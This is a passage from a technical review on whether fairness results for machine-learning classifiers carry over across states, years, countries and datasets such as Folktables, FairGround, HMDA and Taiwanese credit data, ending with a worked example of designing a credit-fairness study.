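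Recording data differently can change a gap even if the people are identical. In one of Schrouff and colleagues' tests, clinicians had recorded most patients' sex in the training data, while patients in the test data reported their own. A lender that counts one late payment as a default has a different label from a lender that counts only three or more. If one lender refuses everybody below a threshold while another sends them to a loan officer, the same gap in predictions can lead to different gaps in loans.

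### Training in one state and testing in another

The census tasks in Folktables allow a direct test of whether a result carries over, because the data for every state come from the same survey questions. Ding and colleagues trained gradient boosted trees on ACSIncome data from one state and tested them in all 50, with race as the sensitive attribute. Accuracy and the demographic parity gap both varied substantially, and either could be higher or lower than in the training state. When they adjusted the thresholds to remove the gap in the training state, it could still reappear in other states.

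Adjusting thresholds is post-processing, so this experiment doesn't test whether a gap closed by a penalty or constraint during training would last longer. But the conditions above apply to any fixed classifier, so there is little reason to expect these in-processing methods to be exempt.

Ghodsi, Alani and Ntoutsi (2022), in *Context matters for fairness*, did include an in-processing method. They trained a linear model separately on 2019 income data from each state and Puerto Rico, and tested each model in all the other places. They then repeated this with a fairness-aware version that combined reweighted data with the Prejudice Remover penalty. The fairness-aware models had smaller gaps in error rates than the plain ones. But in both versions, models trained on a single state generally had larger gaps elsewhere than a model trained on national data that left out the test state.

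This supports training on a wide range of places, but the national data also has far more rows, about 1.67 million compared with Wyoming's 3,154. Training on a national sample of 3,154 people would show how much of the advantage comes from variety rather than size.

Some of the state results are also very noisy. Montana has only 20 Black people in the cleaned data. If a third of them earn over $50,000, their true positive rate is estimated from about seven people, and a rate near 50% would have a standard error of about 19 percentage points. Puerto Rico's results have a different problem. Only 12% of people there have high incomes, and the gap in false negative rates was small because the model missed nearly all high earners in every group.

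Ghodsi and colleagues suggest that the similarity of two states' data could predict how well a model will transfer. Their measure compares the average features of whole states, without using the labels or comparing features within groups, where the conditions above apply. Their evidence is also mixed. North Carolina, the state most similar to the others, has an equalized odds figure of 0.35, compared with 0.30 for Massachusetts, the least similar, and 0.17 for Idaho, in the middle.

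More recent models have the same difficulty. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) tests TabPFN, a model pretrained for tables, after further training on ACSIncome in one state. These are its scores for the worst-off group:

| Tested in | Trained in the same state | Trained in another state |
|---|---|---|
| Arizona | 60.4 | 58.8 (Michigan) |
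| Massachusetts | 77.0 | 62.1 (Arizona) |
| Michigan | 65.0 | 72.2 (Massachusetts) |

The average falls by only 3 points, from 67.5 to 64.3, but this combines a loss of 15 points in Massachusetts with a gain of 7 in Michigan, where the imported model did better than the local one. Base rates may explain both changes. In Ghodsi and colleagues' data, about half of the people in Massachusetts have high incomes, compared with 36% in Arizona and Michigan. A model from Massachusetts will therefore predict high incomes more often, which helps in Michigan if the worst-off group consists of high earners whom the local model misses. By the same reasoning, a model moved from Arizona to Massachusetts should do worse than the local one.

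A robust training method that does not need recorded groups raised the average score after transfer to 68.3, but it lowered the Massachusetts-to-Michigan score from 72.2 to 66.4. Reporting only the average over several transfers would hide this drop.

A researcher who finds a different gap in a second state should check that the difference is larger than the variation between samples from the same state before attributing it to the change of state. *From Fragile to Certified* (2025) measures this kind of sampling variation on HELOC, a dataset about home equity credit. It draws 1,000 rows, trains a classifier, compares the gap in the sample with the gap in the full data, and repeats this 10,000 times. The measured gaps varied widely, although every sample came from the same dataset.

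*Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift* (2022) calculates theoretical bounds on how far a gap could move if the data change by a limited amount, and compares them with actual differences between states and between 2014 and 2018. Such a bound can show that a guarantee is weak, but calculating it requires an estimate of how different the new place is.

### Following a gap over the years

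Results carried over better across years than across places. Ding and colleagues trained models on national data from 2014 and tested them on each year up to 2018. Accuracy fell slightly, but the demographic parity gap stayed essentially constant, both for the baseline and for the methods that edit the data, work during training (in-processing) or adjust the predictions. The in-processing method was the one by Agarwal and colleagues, so there is some direct evidence that its effect lasts for four years.

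These four years were fairly uneventful for the American economy, so a test that includes 2020, when the pandemic abruptly changed who had work, would be more demanding. The result also covers the country as a whole, and gaps in individual states could have moved in opposite directions.

Ding and colleagues also compared one national model with a separate model for each state. The gap here is the share of white people predicted to have a high income minus the share of Black people:

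| | National: accuracy | National: gap | By state: accuracy | By state: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain baseline | 81.7% | 17.7 points | 82.8% | 16.9 points |
| Learned fair representations (LFR) | 78.7% | 16.6 points | 79.4% | 14.0 points |
| Adjusted thresholds | 79.2% | 0.3 points | 80.2% | −0.6 points |

With adjusted thresholds, training models by state instead of nationally raises accuracy by 1 point. But the plain baseline gains 1.1 points from the same change, and removing the gap lowers accuracy by about 2.5 points either way. The gain therefore comes from training local models, not from applying the fairness method locally. LFR does work better locally, narrowing the gap by 2.9 points when applied by state and 1.1 points when applied nationally.

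The effects also differed by state. LFR reduced the gap by 10% in some states and by almost nothing in others, and adjusting thresholds lowered accuracy by less than 1 point in some and by nearly 5 in others. A test on a single state could produce any of these results.

### From American to Colombian patients

The tests above all stay within one country and one survey. Schrouff and colleagues trained a model to recognize skin conditions on 12,024 cases from clinics in two US states, then tested it on 1,843 cases from Colombia. The largest difference in accuracy between age groups was 1.05 points on US test cases and 12.86 points on Colombian ones.

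To find out why, they tested whether the two datasets differed in patients' ages, then in the conditions of patients of the same age and sex, and then in the photographs of patients with the same condition, age and sex. All three differed. For example, older women with one common condition typically had three photographs per case in the American data and five in the Colombian data. Methods that assume only one kind of change would not have been enough.

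Their second test shows that the groups a model serves worse can change even when the size of the gap doesn't. They trained a model on data from general intensive care units to predict which patients would stay more than three days, then applied it to specialized heart units. The largest performance gap between age groups was about 7 points in both. But the model served patients aged 45 to 64 worse than others in the general units and better than others in the heart units.

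### FairGround's collections

A claim about algorithms in general requires a set of datasets, and most papers choose the usual ones. *Bias Begins with Data* proposes choosing scenarios on which fairness methods behave differently. For each of FairGround's 136 scenarios, it records how much seven methods changed two accuracy measures and two fairness measures compared with the baseline. It then correlates these changes between every pair of scenarios.

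The selection starts with the scenario that has the lowest average correlation with all the others. It then repeatedly adds the scenario with the lowest average correlation with those already chosen, using each dataset only once. It can stop at five scenarios or continue until every remaining candidate has an average correlation of zero or more with those chosen, which happens after 22 scenarios.

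The argument for this is that results on ten similar datasets will be much the same. On Adult, COMPAS and German Credit alone, three of the seven methods never come first on either fairness measure. With all 44 datasets, every method comes first at least once. Some of this difference is luck, since a larger set gives each method more chances to come first.

The main weakness of this selection is that noise also produces low correlations. If a scenario has no gap to reduce, the changes on it are mostly random and will not match those on any other scenario. The first scenario selected is ACSPublicCoverage by race, on which Han and colleagues' baseline had a demographic parity gap of only 0.5 points in California. The second is a heart disease table with 303 patients. Removing scenarios with negligible or very uncertain baseline gaps first would make the selection more convincing.

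The rule of using each dataset once also allows repeated data, because FairGround counts versions of a file as separate datasets. The 22 scenarios come from 12 sources and include six census tables, three versions each of COMPAS and German Credit, and two of Communities and Crime. Two of the German Credit versions contain the same 1,000 borrowers and use age as the sensitive attribute.

Other papers vary the task instead of the source. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) uses 120 tasks from the 2018 American Community Survey, made by combining the five Folktables labels with three sensitive attributes and eight states. This design is good for studying states or attributes, since everything else stays the same, but an average over the 120 tasks is weak evidence about lending or courts. The paper adds 12 tasks from six other datasets for this reason.

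FairGround contains only tables. *Face4FairShifts* (2025) provides face images from several visual domains, which differ from one another more than those in comparable datasets.

### Beyond the United States

Nearly 60% of FairGround's datasets come from the United States. The rest are less varied than they look, because all four German datasets are versions of German Credit and four of the six Portuguese ones are versions of Bank Marketing.

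FairGround offers a collection of ten datasets, with at most one per country. One is simulated, and none comes specifically from Africa or Latin America. The task also changes with the country, from health insurance in the United States to credit cards in Taiwan. If a method fails on the Taiwanese data, the cause could be the country, the task, the year or the way the bank kept its records.

Legast, Koutsoviti-Koumeri and colleagues (2024), in *Exploration of Potential New Benchmark for Fairness Evaluation in Europe*, looked for a European replacement for the standard tables. They wanted open data about Europeans, no more than 25 years old, with an outcome that is good or bad for the person. They started from a search engine with over 200 datasets. Filtering for tables with a suitable outcome left 22, of which 14 were American and three European. One was too old, and another, the 2001 Dutch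 census, requires approval for access. Only Student Performance, about pupils at two Portuguese secondary schools, met every condition.

The UCI Student Performance dataset is a weak benchmark. The larger of its two tables has 649 students, so even if the two groups are equal in size, a gap between rates near 50% has a standard error of about 4 percentage points when each student is tested once. The baseline had almost no demographic parity or equal opportunity gap between girls and boys. Its predictions did differ by age, but older students are mostly those who have already failed a year, and a school may reasonably use past failures to predict future ones.

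Legast and colleagues also ran one in-processing method on Adult, COMPAS and Student Performance, varying the constraint from zero to its maximum. The gaps generally shrank on Adult, but on COMPAS they grew over much of the range and shrank only under strong constraints, when accuracy also fell. On Student Performance, with sex as the protected attribute, no setting beat the unconstrained model on demographic parity or equal opportunity.

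However, their unconstrained model on Adult was already close to fair on every measure, whereas an ordinary baseline has a demographic parity gap of about 17 points by sex. So setting this method's constraint to zero doesn't seem to produce an ordinary baseline, and the comparison should include one trained separately. Legast and colleagues recommend using data that isn't open where necessary. That is probably right for Europe, even though restricted access makes results harder for others to check.

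### Simulated data

In a simulation, the researcher knows the true outcome for everyone, including people a lender refused or the police missed. The researcher can also change one condition at a time and generate as many people as the test needs. This makes simulations the best way to check that an algorithm does what its theory predicts.

Asiaee and Aryan generated data in which only the base rates changed. The equalized odds gap stayed at about 3 points, while the demographic parity gap rose from almost zero to over 20, as their formula predicts. But they built the data to satisfy the formula's assumption, so the result confirms the algebra but does not show how often real populations change this way.

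Resampling a real dataset is a compromise. Asiaee and Aryan resampled Adult so that the shares of high earners in its two groups were 20% and 25%, 15% and 40%, or 8% and 45%. An unadjusted model had demographic parity gaps of 14.9, 18.9 and 21.6 points, respectively. The gaps grow as the difference in shares grows, as expected, but too slowly for a single classifier with fixed error rates and the reported accuracy of about 85%. Something besides the base rates must therefore have differed between the tests.

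The usual objection to simulations is that researchers can, even unintentionally, generate data that suit their own method. Most real tables also have more structure than simulated ones. The three simulated datasets in FairGround have four columns each, which leaves few other features from which to infer the sensitive attribute. A fair test should include data that violate the method's assumptions and should show how quickly its results get worse.

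### A worked choice: refusing reliable borrowers

Suppose a researcher wants to claim that an in-processing method makes loan decisions fairer to women by narrowing the gap between women's and men's refusal rates among applicants who would repay. The data must record sex and repayment.

Adult has no loans, and nobody can recover the borrowers' sex from German Credit. The largest loan table in FairGround, with 2 million rows, comes from the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act (HMDA), which requires American lenders to report mortgage applications. It includes applicants' sex and race, and it covers refused applicants, whom most loan data omit. But it records the lender's decision, not repayment. A model trained on it learns to imitate lenders, including any discrimination, and equal opportunity would then apply to the people lenders approved instead of the people who would repay. HMDA is better suited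 to claims about disparities in approval. Since the collection is still growing, a researcher could train on one year and test on a later one.

The Taiwanese Credit Card Default table is the best of the standard choices. The researcher should reverse its label so that the true positive rate is the share of reliable clients who are approved. If 30% of the rows are held out, the smaller group contains a third of the reliable clients, and the model approves 85% of all reliable clients, then the equal opportunity gap has a standard error of about 0.9 percentage points. The data can therefore reveal a gap of 2 points or more.

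If the baseline gap is below 2 points, this dataset has no clear disparity between women and men for the method to reduce. Switching to education or marital status until a gap appears would change the claim, and the paper would have to report every attribute tried.

South German Credit can serve as a second test, with age as the sensitive attribute. It has only 1,000 borrowers, which is enough to confirm a large effect or reveal a failure. It can't be used to replicate the result for women.

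Neither table includes people whom the lender refused. A partial check is to hide the outcomes of the riskiest 30% of the Taiwanese clients during training and test on everybody. If the gap between groups is much larger among all clients than among the other 70%, results based only on accepted borrowers are unreliable for this method. Passing the check doesn't prove that the results carry over to real refused applicants, who may differ in ways that nobody recorded.

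The paper should then state:

- the country, dates and lender, and whether refused applicants are missing
- who recorded the sensitive attribute, and how many people from each group are in the test set
- which outcome is coded as 1, and what counts as a default
- the threshold, and what happens to an applicant who falls below it
- each group's approval rate, true positive rate and false positive rate before and after, with intervals that cover both the test sample and retraining
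- every other dataset, attribute, period or lender tried, including those where the method made no difference

These data could support the claim that, among people in Taiwan who already had a credit card in 2005, the method narrowed the gap between women and men in how often the model wrongly predicted default for clients who repaid. To make the same claim about applicants at a bank today, the researcher would need that bank's recent applications, and repayment records for at least a random sample of people it would normally refuse.
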